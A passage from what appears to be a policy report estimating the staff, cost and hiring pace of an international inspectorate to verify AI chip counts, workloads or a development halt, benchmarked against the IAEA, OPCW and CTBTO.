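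Part of the gap between the two estimates exists because the IAEA spends 22 percent of its verification budget on instruments and sample analysis, and a chip-counting inspectorate would need less of both. The rest may be work missing from the task list. If the IAEA's ratio is the better guide for the visits, the total with plant monitors added is about 1,590. The two methods also rely on some of the same evidence, since the assumptions about field days and support staff come from the IAEA. An error that affected both would not show up as a disagreement between them.

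The simpler ratios give estimates further from the task-based total. The IAEA's ratio of staff to sites gives only 410 people, because its average site receives about ten inspector-days a year, while a data center in the central case receives 32. Correcting for this roughly triples the estimate, to about 1,260. The OPCW's ratio of staff to inspections gives 2,080, twice the task-based total.

Scaling cannot provide a staffing estimate for workload checks, because none of the three bodies recomputes anything. For a halt agreement, even the largest result in the scaling table is less than half of the task-based total, because the existing bodies no longer keep hundreds of people on continuous watch.

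### Comparison with the existing bodies

A chip-counting inspectorate would be slightly smaller than the IAEA's verification operation, which has 1,150 people including administration. It would be twice the assumed size of the OPCW and more than three times that of the CTBTO. A workload-checking inspectorate would be about a third larger than the IAEA's operation. A halt inspectorate would have two and a half times as many staff as the IAEA's operation, the OPCW and the CTBTO combined.

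If a post costs €140,000 a year and salaries take 70 percent of the budget, as assumed earlier for the IAEA, the three scenarios would cost roughly €200 million, €310 million and €970 million a year. The first is close to the €218 million the IAEA spends on verification, including a share of its administrative costs. The last is more than twice the agency's operating budget of €436 million. Higher pay for engineers would raise all three figures, but the first only modestly.

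Stein and colleagues estimate that auditing AI companies in one jurisdiction would take hundreds of employees. The closest equivalents in the workload-checking case are the 120 machine-learning engineers and 60 security engineers, who total about 290 with support staff.

### Growth in the first years

No one seems to have published year-by-year staff numbers for the early years of the IAEA, the OPCW or the CTBTO. The available evidence suggests that a new inspectorate would struggle to grow as fast as an AI agreement would require. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after the agency's founding. That delay was due more to politics than recruitment, but an AI agreement would probably need inspectors within months.

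The IAEA now hires 15 to 25 inspectors a year from about 250 applications, according to a Spanish-language IAEA publication. At that rate, hiring the 290 people needed in the central case to count chips and carry out challenge inspections would take 12 to 19 years, even if none left.

A faster plan would be to recruit 150 field staff a year, six to ten times the IAEA's intake. At the IAEA's number of applicants per post, this would take 1,500 to 2,500 applications a year. If 7 percent of staff left each year, about the rate the IAEA's hiring implies, the inspectorate would have 540 field staff after four years, enough for a chip-counting agreement. Because new recruits need training, the last group would not be fully useful until the fifth year. With a seven-year limit on service like the OPCW's, the inspectorate would then have to replace about 76 field staff every year.

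A small inspectorate could still cover much of the world's AI compute early on. Two counts a year at each of the 99 sites on Epoch AI's list would take 53 inspectors, and those sites hold almost half of the world's AI compute. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also recommends that inspections focus on the largest clusters. The inspectorate could add the remaining 400 sites as it trained more people, although a government that wanted to cheat would know which sites were still unvisited.

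The work is also heaviest at the beginning. Fitting taps and sensors at 500 sites takes 20,000 inspector-days. Finishing in two years would take 167 people instead of the 67 in the central case. Under the draft treaty, states have 120 days to register their clusters. Checking all 500 registered sites once in that time would take 8,000 inspector-days, or 400 inspectors at the normal rate of field work, before the new body had trained anyone. Scher and colleagues propose to build up to their full agreement in stages, which would help. States would still have to lend most of the first inspectors from their own export-control agencies, militaries and data-center companies, and the inspectorate would have to check the work of people whose governments it was inspecting.
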